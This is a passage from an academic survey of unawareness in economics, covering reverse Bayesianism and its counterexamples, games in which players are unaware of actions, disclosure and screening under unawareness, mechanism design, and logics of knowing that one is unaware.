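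Mahtani looks for the missing information in attitudes that people already have towards things they are not thinking about. Suppose the guest learns that there is another tenant. He is mildly surprised if this is his first visit and the flat looks like communal accommodation, but astonished if he is a close friend who has stayed there many times. She argues that he must have had some attitude to the idea all along, since otherwise nothing in his mind would explain the difference. If that attitude was a probability, and some evidence such as the tone of the singing brought the idea to mind, ordinary conditioning can account for the change.

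This account suits people who could have thought of the possibility but did not, and Mahtani accepts that it may amount to denying that they were unaware. It helps less with people who lack a concept, and she does not try to explain cases of radically new concepts. But her counterexamples work whether or not this account correctly explains the difference between the two stories.

### When a new idea is evidence

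Steele and Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of something can itself be relevant to old questions. For example, nineteenth-century physicists had considered whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion. Einstein changed their relative confidence in the possible answers by making them aware of special relativity.

Suppose a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working. He gives probability 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to an innocent friendship. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him, and he now gives probability 0.5 to a party.

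| | Affair | Friendship, no party | Friendship, party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.2 | not conceived |
| Afterwards | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The two old states keep their ratio of 4 to 1, as Karni and Vierø require. But the probability that the pair are just friends has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 and is now higher than the probability that they are having an affair, so Bradley's more general version fails.

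This suggests a weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity. Probabilities should stay the same conditional on how things were before, in this case on there being no party. They leave open whether a rational person could violate it under expansion, but they reject it for refinement.

Their counterexample is a filmgoer whose local cinema is showing a foreign film. She has wondered whether it will be in French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. Then she realises that the difficulty of the language will also matter to her. She knows that the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects simple language, which she associates with thrillers. For illustration, suppose she previously thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely. If she now gives simple language probability 0.8, and a thriller probability 0.7 given simple language and 0.3 given difficult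 language, the probability of a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Both rules would have kept it at 0.5, because her new awareness only splits each old state.

The coin example violates the weaker rule too. Before the discovery, "heads or lion" covered every case, and the lion had probability 0.5. If we then take the natural answer of 0.3 for the lion and 0.5 for heads, the lion's probability given "heads or lion" falls to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

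One could object that the filmgoer already had the evidence about the owner and failed to use it. Steele and Stefánsson agree, but reply that she noticed the failure only by becoming more aware. They also ask why anyone should preserve opinions they have just found to be flawed. The reply is convincing because, like Watson in Galanis's variant of the lattice, she lacked the dimension that connects two facts, and an agent who reasons well will connect them once she has it.

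In draft work, Steele and Stefánsson tried to limit reverse Bayesianism to pairs of propositions for which the discovery is evidentially irrelevant. A discovery counted as irrelevant to A and B if both were incompatible with the new possibilities, or if conditioning on those possibilities left the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. This restriction worked in the example of the other tenant. But Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and the lion, so its discovery counts as irrelevant to them and their probabilities must stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, each gets 0.4, and the probability of tails rises to 0.6 even though everyone knows the coin is fair.

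After Mahtani pointed this out, Steele and Stefánsson added the requirement that Awareness Rigidity hold for the two propositions in question. The restricted rule is now true as a matter of logic, because its conditions entail that the ratio stays the same. It therefore identifies cases in which old beliefs stay the same, but not when they should. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general conservative rule for growing awareness.

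The best-known practical argument for conditioning also does not carry over to reverse Bayesianism, at least in its usual form. If someone plans to revise her probabilities in any way other than conditioning, a bettor can offer her a set of bets that she finds fair but that together guarantee her a loss. The argument applies only to planned revisions, and nobody can plan for a particular discovery she has not yet conceived of.

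The counterexamples don't refute Karni and Vierø's theorem, because the filmgoer violates its axioms. Before the discovery, she was indifferent between a bet on a thriller and the same bet on a comedy. Afterwards she prefers the bet on the thriller, which violates projection consistency. The counterexamples show that a reasonable person can violate the axioms, so the axioms describe agents whose discoveries give them no information about the relative likelihood of possibilities they already knew about.

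### Discoveries that make old states impossible

The 2020 paper by Karni, Vierø and Valenzuela-Stookey allows for one kind of news. In their example, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without it he will be ready to compete next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he is equally likely to be ready next month or only next year. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation, cannot compete next month, and may never compete again.

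| If he takes the drug | If he does not | Before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready next month | Ready next year | 0.5 | impossible |
| Ready next year | Ready next year | 0.5 | possible |
| Never competes again | Ready next year | not conceived | possible |

In the original model, a state with positive probability keeps a positive probability after a discovery. The revised axiom requires consistent preferences only on states that the person considers possible both before and after the discovery. The ratios between the probabilities of these states then stay the same. In the athlete's case, only one old state remains possible, so the axiom doesn't constrain his new probabilities.

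One could get the same final probabilities in two steps, by first adding the new state and later using ordinary conditioning to remove the old one. But if the athlete has to decide after only the first step, he may take the drug, because he still thinks it could make him ready next month.

Karni and his co-authors justify treating impossibility as a special case by arguing that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can only support one, never prove it. This reasoning does not cover the filmgoer or the physicists' gradual changes of mind, because evidence can also make one surviving hypothesis more probable than another. The amendment handles discoveries that eliminate an old possibility, but it does not answer Steele and Stefánsson's main objection.

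### An agent who doubts her prior

In a note of October 2025 that he calls preliminary, Schipper takes up the broader question of why a person should trust the probabilities she based on a list of possibilities that turns out to be defective. He adapts a 2012 model by Pietro Ortoleva, in which a person has several candidate priors, gives each a second-order probability, and acts on the most probable one.

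Suppose the buyer is 90 per cent confident that the probability of an innovation is 1/2 and 10 per cent confident that it is 2/3. She acts on the more probable candidate, 1/2. After she hears of the lawsuit, she must extend each candidate to the four full states, and reverse Bayesianism allows many extensions. Suppose she considers ten extensions of the first candidate, which all keep the innovation at 1/2 but differ about the lawsuit, and only one of the second. If she divides the 90 per cent equally among the ten, each has a second-order probability of 0.09, while the extension of the second candidate has 0.10. She therefore acts on the second candidate, and her working probability of an innovation rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

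She has applied reverse Bayesianism to every candidate and to her confidence in them, yet an observer would see her violate it. (The figures Schipper prints for the last extension, 2/4, 1/4, 1/16 and 3/16, would give the innovation a probability of 3/4. An extension he gives earlier, 3/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, keeps it at 2/3.) The violation can occur however small her initial doubt is, if the favoured candidate splits into enough versions.

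The result depends heavily on her acting on the single most probable candidate. If she averaged them instead, the innovation would have probability 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, both before and after. The jump also has little to do with the lawsuit, since it comes from the number of ways she divides her favoured opinion. The note shows that a doubtful agent can drop her prior while following the rule at a higher level, but not that she has a good reason to.

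Schipper expects reverse Bayesianism to become more useful because economists who study contracts often need to know how relative probabilities change when one party becomes aware of something, and the rule specifies this.

### Counting new species

A biologist sampling animals on an unexplored island cannot assign a probability to finding a particular unknown species, but she can assign one to the next animal being from a species she has not seen. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, characterizes such beliefs through a person's choices and relates reverse Bayesianism to exchangeable random partitions. Here, a partition groups the sampled animals by species, and it is exchangeable if its probability depends only on how many animals are in each group, not on the order in which they were found.

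In the simplest form of a standard rule long familiar in population genetics, a type that has appeared m times in n draws has probability m/(n + 1) of appearing next, and a new type has probability 1/(n + 1). Suppose someone has drawn two red balls and one blue ball from an urn of unknown colours. Her probabilities for the next draw are 2/4 for red, 1/4 for blue and 1/4 for a new colour. If the next ball is green, they become 2/5 for red and 1/5 each for blue, green and another new colour. Red is still twice as likely as blue, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

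The rule also fixes the probability of the new possibility, which reverse Bayesianism leaves open. Because "a new colour" was already one of her states, the discovery of green divides that state, and the modeller need not choose between refinement and expansion. These advantages depend on exchangeability, which suits an urn, where finding green carries no information about the relative probability of red and blue. The man who hears of the surprise party is in a different position, because the new possibility is a new explanation of what he saw.

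## Games in which players are unaware of actions

A player who becomes aware of more in a game may gain new actions to choose from as well as new beliefs. Someone who has never thought of an action cannot choose it, prepare for another player to choose it, or expect others to prepare for it.

Economists use a tree to describe a game that unfolds over time. Each node is a point where a player must act, the branches from it are the available actions, and every path ends in payoffs for the players. If a player does not know which action someone else has taken, she cannot tell some nodes apart, and these nodes form an information set. This is how the tree represents uncertainty about where she is in the game. But the standard theory assumes that every player has the whole tree in mind, knows that the others do too, and so on. It therefore cannot represent a player who has not conceived of some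 action.

### An action the buyer has never thought of

Suppose the buyer of the firm has thought of two responses to the owner's offer, buying and walking away. She could also propose a partnership, but the idea has never occurred to her. The owner has thought of it and must decide whether to mention it.

| The buyer's response | Owner's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 6 | 1 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0 |
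| Propose a partnership | 3 | 4 |

If the owner mentions a partnership, the buyer proposes one, because it gives her 4, her best payoff, and he gets 3. If he says nothing, she chooses between buying, which gives her 1, and walking away, which gives her 0. She buys and he gets 6, so he is better off saying nothing. But if buying gave her −1 instead of 1, an unaware buyer would walk away and he would get nothing, so he would do better to mention the partnership and get 3.

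A buyer who is aware of the partnership would not behave the same way, whatever she believed about the owner. She would propose it whether or not he mentioned it, so he would gain nothing by keeping quiet. A modeller could make her buy by assuming she believes a partnership is certain to fail, but then the owner could not change her mind just by mentioning one, because she would already have considered it.

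### A family of trees

*Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2013) replaces the single game tree with a family of trees. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) restates this generalized extensive form and strengthens one of its conditions.

The richest tree contains every physical move, and removing actions from it gives the poorer trees. A tree T′ is at most as rich as T″, written T′ ≼ T″, if every node of T′ also appears in T″. For any two trees, the family includes a least rich tree that contains both, so some tree has all the actions a player comes to think of. Removing actions must leave everyone who moves at a node at least one action there, and it cannot end a path where the real game would continue or delete a node from the middle of a path. Each tree has its own copy of any node it shares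 with other trees.

The partnership game needs two trees. In the rich tree, the owner either mentions the partnership or does not, and after either move the buyer has three actions. In the poor tree, the owner has nothing to decide, and the buyer can only buy or walk away.

Let h(n) be a player's information set at node n. In a standard game, n always belongs to h(n), but here h(n) may lie in a poorer tree. If the owner says nothing, the buyer is at a node of the rich tree where she has three actions, but her information set contains only the copy of that node in the poor tree, where she has two. If she decides to buy there, she also buys in the rich tree. If the owner mentions a partnership, her information set lies in the rich tree. The owner always reasons in the rich tree, so he can work out how she will respond in either case.

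The main conditions on information sets resemble those on possibility sets in the lattice of state spaces.

| Condition | What it requires | In the partnership game |
|---|---|---|
| Confined awareness | h(n) lies within one tree, no richer than the tree that contains n | The buyer has one picture of the game at a time |
| Introspection | If n′ is in h(n), then h(n′) = h(n) | She knows what she considers possible |
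| No divining | A player who thinks in a tree T expects to think within T later | Before the owner mentions a partnership, she does not expect to learn of new actions |
| No imaginary actions | Every action she has in mind at n is really available at n | She cannot think that she has an option she lacks |
| Nondelusion | h(n) contains a copy of n | She does not invent a false history to explain where she is |
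| Perfect recall | She remembers what she did, knew and was aware of at her earlier moves | Once she has heard of a partnership, she does not forget it |

Confined awareness and perfect recall together imply that awareness can only grow along a path. Ruling out imaginary actions makes the model simpler but less general, since people sometimes count on an option that turns out not to exist.

In standard game theory, a strategy is a plan a player could make before the game starts, with an action for each of her information sets. The unaware buyer cannot make such a plan, because she does not know that she might hear of a partnership. Foo and Schipper therefore treat a strategy as a list of what a player would do for each set of nodes she might consider possible. The owner uses the whole list to predict what the buyer will do, but the buyer can understand only the part that concerns the poor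 tree.

### Rival ways to describe the same game

Schipper compares several formalisms using an example by Yossi Feinberg. Alice, a baker, has to deliver pastries to Bob's coffee shop on Monday or pay a penalty for delivering later in the week. On Monday morning Bob notices roadwork that is likely to delay her. He believes she is unaware of it, and he can call her to agree on a later delivery. Alice's worker Carol noticed the roadwork on Sunday and can email Alice, but Bob has never thought of Carol. Carol appears in only one of the game's three trees.

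| Tree | What it contains | Who thinks in it |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest | Alice's delivery, without roadwork | Alice, if nobody tells her about roadwork |
| Middle | Roadwork and Bob's call as well | Bob, once he has noticed the roadwork |
| Richest | Carol and her email as well | Carol, and Alice after the email |

Feinberg specifies each player's view of the game at each decision node, then each player's view of the others' views, and so on without end. His model therefore contains infinitely many copies of the three trees. Every view is explicit, but the model is cumbersome even for a small game.

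Halpern and Rêgo's augmented games need only the three trees and a function F. For each history (a sequence of moves) in each tree, F gives the tree that the player at that point has in mind and her information set in that tree. Applying F repeatedly gives higher-order views. For example, F gives Carol the richest tree. At Bob's nodes in that tree, F gives the middle tree, and at Alice's nodes in the middle tree, it gives the poorest one. So Carol thinks that Bob thinks that Alice has never thought of roadwork. Simon Grant and John Quiggin use a similar function that gives the endings of the game that a player is aware of.

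In all three formalisms, some information sets contain histories that the player cannot conceive of. For example, when there is no roadwork, Alice's information set in the richest tree also includes a history in which there is roadwork and nobody tells her. Schipper interprets this as implicit knowledge, because Alice cannot consider that history possible without having thought of roadwork. In the generalized extensive form, her information set lies in the poorest tree and contains only histories she can conceive of.

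Schipper helped develop the model he prefers here, and his objection continues the earlier dispute about awareness structures. A game needs a record of implicit information less than an awareness structure does, because the game already specifies what Alice considers possible after Carol's email. Foo and Schipper write that all these approaches represent unawareness in the same basic way, as missing concepts. An analyst choosing between them is therefore mostly choosing how to write a game down.

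### When play reveals new actions

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Halpern and Rêgo defined Nash equilibrium for their augmented games. They later added sequential equilibrium, a stricter version that also requires sensible behaviour at points the players do not expect to reach. Grant and Quiggin also defined sequential equilibrium for their own model. Extending these equilibrium concepts to games with unawareness poses little mathematical difficulty, but Schipper doubts that they still make sense there.

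An equilibrium requires players to have correct expectations of each other's strategies. The usual informal justification is that they have played the game many times and learned what to expect. But a player cannot have learned how others respond to an action she has never conceived of. If such an action appears during play, the players need new expectations but have no experience from which to form them. Schipper allows equilibrium where awareness never changes along the path players actually follow, or where players who become aware somehow also learn the new convention.

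An extension of the partnership game shows the problem. Suppose that mentioning a partnership rules out a sale, and that the owner and the buyer must then each prepare one of two business plans without consulting the other. If they prepare different plans, both get nothing. The owner's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Buyer prepares plan A | Buyer prepares plan B |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner prepares plan A** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |
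| **Owner prepares plan B** | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

If the owner says nothing, the buyer still buys, and the owner gets a payoff of 6. In one equilibrium he mentions the partnership and both prepare plan A. In another he says nothing, because if he spoke both would prepare plan B and he would get only 3. The second equilibrium requires the buyer to have a settled expectation about how to run a partnership, even though a partnership has never occurred to her.

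Heifetz, Meier and Schipper instead use extensive-form rationalizability, a solution concept that David Pearce introduced in 1984 for standard games. It starts with every possible strategy and removes, in rounds, those that a rational player could not choose given what remains. Here it works as follows:

1. An unaware buyer buys, because 1 is better than 0.
2. The owner can therefore count on 6 if he says nothing. He will not mention the partnership and then prepare plan B, which would give him at most 3.
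3. A buyer who hears about the partnership concludes that the owner is preparing plan A, so she prepares plan A too.
4. The owner expects 8 from mentioning the partnership, so he mentions it.

In the third step, the buyer uses forward induction, which means she infers what the owner will do next from his past move. Schipper considers this especially important under unawareness. A player who becomes aware of something is surprised by definition, and if another player's move caused the surprise, she should ask why he made it instead of dismissing it as a mistake.

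The argument against relying on a ready-made convention is convincing, but rationalizability also requires a lot of the buyer. Just after learning that her picture of the game was incomplete, she has to work out what the owner expected her to do while she was unaware. A buyer who stops reasoning earlier might prepare plan B because it could give her 4, and the owner would then regret speaking.

Schipper's 2021 paper *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* gives equilibrium a more limited role. Some games are self-destroying, which means that playing them once changes how the players see them. After each round, the players face a game enlarged by the actions they have discovered. If they choose rationalizable strategies each time, this process can lead to a self-confirming game, in which play reveals nothing new. Such a game has a self-confirming equilibrium, in which no player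 observes anything that contradicts her beliefs, although she may be wrong about what would happen in parts of the game tree that play doesn't reach. Foo and Schipper describe this equilibrium as the result of both discovering features of the game and learning how opponents behave.

A game can be self-confirming even if some players don't fully understand it. In the original partnership game, the owner says nothing, the buyer buys, and nothing she learns makes her think of a partnership, so the same thing can happen every time they meet. If buying instead gives her −1, the owner mentions the partnership, and she is already aware of it the next time they play. Discovery therefore stops when the players no longer have a reason to reveal anything, which may be well before they know the whole game. In 2024, Norimasa Kobayashi and Yasuo Sasaki studied rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium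 in static games, where each player moves once and all move at the same time.

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, applies the 2013 formalism to AI agents that might commit themselves before they have thought of everything relevant. An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best from her starting point, even if she later learns something that would make another action better. In the paper's game of Chicken, a predictor foresees Alice's policy and dares or swerves before she does. If she always dares, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0, but a "crazy" predictor dares regardless and she gets −10. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both types dare and she gets −1. Always daring has an expected payoff of −10p, where p is the probability of a crazy predictor, so she prefers the swerving policy if p is above 1/10. Suppose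 that she first thinks of crazy predictors only when she sees the predictor dare. An "open-minded" Alice then asks what prior probability she should have given them, and swerves if it is above 1/10. A normal predictor can foresee this and dare to make her think of crazy predictors, which leaves her with −1 instead of 0. A closed-minded Alice would avoid this exploitation by ignoring the new possibility, but she would crash into a crazy predictor. The paper favours open-mindedness because it follows the policy that is best by Alice's more aware judgement. Whether it is reasonable to accept the loss to a normal predictor as protection against a crazy one depends on a prior that the formalism does not supply.

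### Kuhn's theorem

A player can randomize in two ways. With a mixed strategy, she chooses a complete strategy at random before the game starts. With a behaviour strategy, she chooses an action at random at each information set, independently of her other choices. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, in a standard game, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy exactly when players have perfect recall. Two strategies are equivalent if they give every node the same probability of being reached, whatever the other players do.

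To see why memory matters, suppose a player has to go left or right twice, and her mixed strategy gives probability 1/2 each to "left, then left" and "right, then right". If she remembers her first move, she can choose it by tossing a coin and then repeat it. If she forgets it, she has to randomize the second move separately, so the two moves will sometimes differ.

Foo and Schipper prove that perfect recall still guarantees that a mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy when players may be unaware of actions. The two strategies must give the same probabilities at the nodes of every tree, including trees that show only a player's incomplete view of the game. They also prove a version for the nodes that play can reach. They treat a mixed strategy as one player's conjecture about what another will do, because a player cannot randomise among strategies that include actions she has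 never thought of.

The theorem depends on nondelusion, which Foo and Schipper use in place of a weaker condition from 2013. Perfect recall ensures that a player remembers her experience, but it doesn't stop her from inventing events to explain how she reached her present position. In Li's game, Bob has never thought of the action Alice takes, so he concludes that she took another. His information set contains no copy of the node he is at, so nondelusion excludes this game. The condition therefore limits the theorem to players whose views of the game are incomplete but not false, even though false reconstructions like Bob's are a natural result of unawareness.

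Kuhn's result also has a converse, which is that players have perfect recall if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Foo and Schipper show by example that this converse fails under unawareness. They recover it only by requiring each player's awareness to stay constant along every path of play in every tree, so players may differ in what they are aware of but cannot become aware of anything new during the game. Game theorists mostly use the original direction, which lets them replace mixed strategies with behaviour strategies and holds even when players' awareness grows during play. Schipper's 2021 existence result for self-confirming equilibrium relies on this direction.

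### What an unaware buyer makes of silence

Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each argued in 1981 that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will reveal it, through a process economists call unraveling. The seller with the best goods proves their quality. Buyers then know that anyone who keeps quiet has something worse, so the seller with the next best goods gains by proving their quality too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by speaking, and buyers can infer his quality from his silence.

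The unraveling argument requires buyers to know what a silent seller could have said. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) shows that it breaks down if buyers may be unaware of some aspect of the goods. Its solution concept, prudent rationalizability, requires players to give some probability to every strategy of the others that they have not yet ruled out. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion using equilibrium. In its example, a restaurant has a rating that its potential customer has never heard of. The paper assumes that the customer's beliefs do not change if the restaurant does not mention the rating, so a restaurant with a below-average rating has no reason to disclose it. The breakdown therefore does not depend on using rationalizability rather than equilibrium.

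Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested the prediction in a laboratory. (This is Ying Xue Li, not the Li of the product model.) The seller's goods have quality 2 or 3 and either feature a or feature b. He earns $4 per unit sold, and the buyer chooses between one and four units. The table gives the buyer's payoff after she pays the seller.

| Units bought | Quality 2, feature a | Quality 2, feature b | Quality 3, feature b | Quality 3, feature a |
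|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14 | $10 | $8 | $7 |
| 2 | $8 | $16 | $12 | $11 |
| 3 | $4 | $10 | $18 | $14 |
| 4 | $1 | $7 | $12 | $20 |

A fully informed buyer wants one, two, three or four units, depending on the column. A buyer who is unaware of the features sees only the payoffs for feature b, so she wants two units of quality 2. If the goods have quality 2 and feature a, the seller therefore earns $8 by not mentioning the feature, but only $4 if the buyer learns of it. He may be vague, for example by saying that the quality is 2 or 3, but he cannot rule out the truth.

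Participants first played 15 rounds in which the goods differed only in quality. In the sixteenth round, the experimenters introduced the features. They told both players in the control treatment, but only the seller in the unawareness treatment, where the buyer saw the new payoff table before choosing only if the seller's message mentioned a feature. This design lets the experimenters study unaware people without asking them about what they are unaware of. It also made the buyer unaware of some of the seller's actions, since no message could mention a feature in the game as she understood it.

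The 2017 draft, which Li and Schipper marked as preliminary, reports on 378 participants in 18 sessions at the University of California, Davis. Each participant took part in only one treatment. In the sixteenth round, 58 of the 189 pairs had goods of quality 2 with feature a, the case where the theory predicts a difference.

| Treatment | Cases | Unraveling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players aware of the features | 35 | 15 | 43% |
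| Buyer initially unaware of the features | 23 | 5 | 22% |

The difference is in the predicted direction, but the evidence for it is weak. A one-sided Fisher exact test gives a p-value of 0.0836, so a difference at least this large in that direction would occur about 8% of the time even if the treatments had no effect on unraveling. The theory also predicts unraveling in all 35 control cases, but it occurred in fewer than half. Li and Schipper suggest that participants may not have reasoned through enough steps, which is a problem for a solution concept that relies on such reasoning.

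They later added two samples from China, whose screens appear in Li and Schipper's *Online Appendix for "Disclosure under Unawareness"* (2025). Payoffs there were in yuan, with every number in the table doubled. The 2025 version of *Disclosure under Unawareness* reports that the findings are consistent with the prediction. But a closer look showed that the outcome arose because buyers became confused when sellers naively told them about the features. In the theory, unraveling fails because the seller keeps quiet and the buyer suspects nothing. The experiment therefore produced the predicted pattern largely for a different reason and gives little support to the theory's explanation.

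### When the person writing the contract is unaware

In the disclosure game, the seller hides information that would hurt him, but Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a case in which the better informed side often wants to disclose what it knows. A principal, such as a government buying a new weapon system, wants to buy some quantity from an agent, the contractor. Only the agent knows his cost per unit, so the principal offers a menu of contracts for the different costs he might have. She is unaware of some of the possible costs, but the agent can make her aware of more of them before she writes the menu.

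Suppose a principal knows only of unit costs 1 and 2 and wants six units from an agent with cost 2. She pays him 12, which just covers his costs. An agent with cost 1 could take the same contract and make a profit of 6, so she has to leave him at least that profit in his own contract. Economists call this an information rent. Now suppose she learns of cost 3 and adds a contract for four units at a price of 12. An agent with cost 2 could take that contract and make a profit of 4, so she has to leave him 4.

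| Agent's cost per unit | Units | Rent before she learns of cost 3 | Rent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | no suitable contract | 0 |

All three kinds of agent can therefore want to tell her about cost 3. Reverse Bayesianism justifies keeping the quantities for costs 1 and 2 the same in the example. The quantity she wants from an agent with cost 2 depends on how likely cost 1 is relative to cost 2, and that ratio does not change when she adds cost 3. In this simple version, the agent with cost 3 only breaks even. Francetich and Schipper use whole-number payments and fractional costs, so rounding leaves him a small profit and thus a strict incentive to speak. They need the strict incentive because rationalizability, unlike equilibrium, has no convention for what people do when they are indifferent.

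They prove that if the principal is unaware only of high costs, every agent with such a cost has an incentive to make her aware of them, since otherwise she would offer him no contract worth taking. With three possible costs, the agents whose costs she already knew about also benefit, as the table shows. With more than three, some of them may be worse off, because after hearing of higher costs she may concentrate her beliefs on those and omit the contract meant for a lower-cost agent, who must then accept one meant for another agent.

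If the principal is unaware only of low costs, no agent tells her about them. A low-cost agent can take a contract meant for an agent with a higher cost and keep the difference, and the other agents would look worse by comparison if she knew that lower costs were possible. So whether she can rely on agents to make her aware of the costs she has missed depends on which costs those are.

These results assume that every agent is aware of all the costs and knows which ones the principal has thought of. The principal must also have regular, single-peaked (log-concave) beliefs and be cautious about dismissing extreme costs she has just heard of. Francetich and Schipper apply reverse Bayesianism only to costs that she cannot rule out after considering why the agent spoke. This restriction lets her learn from the disclosure itself, which unrestricted reverse Bayesianism would not allow.

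### Designing a game without knowing all of it

Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness*, ask how to design rules that get people to share possibilities only some of them have thought of. In the standard Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, participants report how much they value each outcome, and the mechanism selects the outcome with the highest total reported value. Its payments make telling the truth each person's best choice, whatever the others report. But if everyone reports only once, nobody can adjust their reported values to reflect an issue that only someone else has raised.

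In one example, two contractors bid for a project that consists of items a, b and c. Contractor 1 has overlooked c, and contractor 2 has overlooked a. A mediator collects the bids, announces all the items listed, and asks each contractor to add any that were missing from its bid.

| Item | Contractor 1's cost | Contractor 2's cost |
|---|---|---|
| a | 23 | 19, added in the second round |
| b | 41 | 38 |
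| c | 16, added in the second round | 29 |
| Total of first bid | 64 | 67 |
| Total of completed bid | 80 | 86 |

Contractor 1 is cheaper both times, so pooling their awareness does not change the winner. But if item c had cost him 25, his completed bid would have been 89, and the more expensive contractor would have won a single round of bidding.

A participant might keep quiet about an issue because raising it could cost him money. The mechanism therefore pays a bonus to a participant who, before anyone else, reports everything that the group turns out to be aware of. The others share the cost of the bonus equally. In the example, neither contractor earns it, because neither thought of all three items on his own.

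Pram and Schipper prove that with these payments, truthful reporting is best for each participant at every point in the process, whatever the others do. The mechanism then takes at most three rounds to choose the outcome with the highest total value, given everything that any participant is aware of. The result does not depend on what participants believe about each other's awareness, so it avoids the dispute over whether to use equilibrium or rationalizability. They also prove that a version of the mechanism never runs a deficit, even if participants raise issues the organiser had not foreseen.

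The organiser cannot announce in advance which outcome will follow from which reports, because she may be unaware of some outcomes. She can only promise to choose the one that is most valuable given what the group understands at the end, and participants have to trust that promise. The proofs also assume that people value an extra dollar the same at every level of wealth, and that each person's valuation depends only on his own information. A participant may overlook an item but cannot be wrong about the cost of an item he has in mind. These assumptions exclude cases where contractors learn about their own costs from a rival's bid, which often happens in complex projects.

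The no-deficit version can still leave a contractor with a loss. If the buyer in the example values the project at 100, she pays 80, but contractor 1 receives nothing for work that costs him 80. This can also happen in the standard mechanism without any unawareness. For procurement, Pram and Schipper therefore propose a version of the reverse second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. With the completed bids above, contractor 1 would receive 86 and make a profit of 6.

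## Reasoning about what one has not thought of

A family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist expects the oncologist to have thought of treatments that he has not. He cannot name one, because then he would have thought of it. So he cannot know "I am unaware of this particular treatment", but he can know "there is a treatment I am unaware of", and he acts on that knowledge when he writes the referral. Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* uses this example to show that people often know they are unaware of something. In the lattice model, by contrast, the buyer of the firm does not suspect that she is unaware of anything.

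### Why the buyer suspects nothing

The buyer reasons within the innovation space. At both of its states she is aware of everything that can be expressed in that space, so as far as she can tell, nothing is missing.

The lattice has no separate event for a general suspicion that she is unaware of something. She is unaware of something at six of the nine states ("lawsuit", "no lawsuit" and the four full states). These six states are also the event that she is unaware of the lawsuit, and KU introspection prevents her from knowing that event. The other three states do not form an event, because the set contains "innovation" but not s₁, a fuller version of the same state.

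Belardinelli and Schipper add implicit knowledge to the lattice. In their model, a person who is unaware of an event implicitly knows that she is unaware of it, but never knows this explicitly. The model therefore does not describe the doctor, whose suspicion is a conscious reason for the referral.

A single state space does no better. Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, drops necessitation and treats ¬K(S) as the agent's lack of knowledge. The only assumptions are monotonicity and truth, K(E) ⊆ E. By truth, K¬K(S) lies within ¬K(S). By monotonicity, it lies within K(S). These two sets have no state in common, so

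K¬K(S) = ∅.

Rathke concludes that an agent cannot know whether she knows everything, but the proof shows only that she never knows that she fails to know S. In an ordinary partition model, which satisfies both assumptions, she knows at every state that she does know S. Also, under monotonicity, an agent who does not know S knows no event at all, so she does not know that she fails to know S. The result therefore has little to do with the doctor, who knows a great deal of medicine and suspects that there is more.

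Rathke adds a second stage, at which the agent can know more than before. If she learns an event that holds only at states where she previously knew nothing, she can know that her earlier knowledge was incomplete, but she still cannot know that her current knowledge is incomplete.

### Something he knows, and knowing there is something

Halpern and Rêgo add variables that stand for sentences to Fagin and Halpern's awareness structures. Let X mean that the doctor explicitly knows something, A_d that he is aware of it and A_o that the oncologist is. The logic then distinguishes two claims by the order of their parts:

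- X∃x(A_o x and not A_d x): he knows that there is something the oncologist is aware of and he is not;
- ∃x X(A_o x and not A_d x): there is something of which he knows that the oncologist is aware of it and he is not.

If awareness depends only on elementary sentences (is "propositionally determined"), only the claim that begins with X can be true, because explicit knowledge about a particular x requires awareness of x.

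The variable ranges over sentences, not sets of states, because the lists of what people are aware of contain sentences. Its range excludes sentences that contain "for every x" or "there is an x". Otherwise, checking whether "every sentence is true" is true would require checking that same sentence. Halpern and Rêgo give a complete set of axioms. They also prove that a computer could list all the valid sentences of the logic, but that no procedure can decide for every sentence whether it is valid.

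In one example, a broker knows that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings and that an investor is unaware of this. The investor knows that the broker is aware of something he himself is not. Oddly, the broker does not know the general statement that he is aware of something the investor isn't, because that statement is not on the list of sentences he is aware of.

The usual assumption about elementary sentences prevents this oddity, but it also implies that everyone has thought of the sentence "There is something I am unaware of", because that sentence contains no elementary sentence. Halpern and Rêgo doubt that this is reasonable and propose a weaker assumption. They later pointed out that the weaker assumption makes a difference only for someone who is aware of no elementary sentences.

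A more serious defect of the logic is that a person who is unaware of something always knows that she is. Every state has the same vocabulary, and her list is the same at all the states she considers possible, so a sentence missing from the list at one of these states is missing at all of them. The logic therefore cannot represent a buyer who is unsure whether she has overlooked something. The lattice cannot either, because there she can never suspect that she has.

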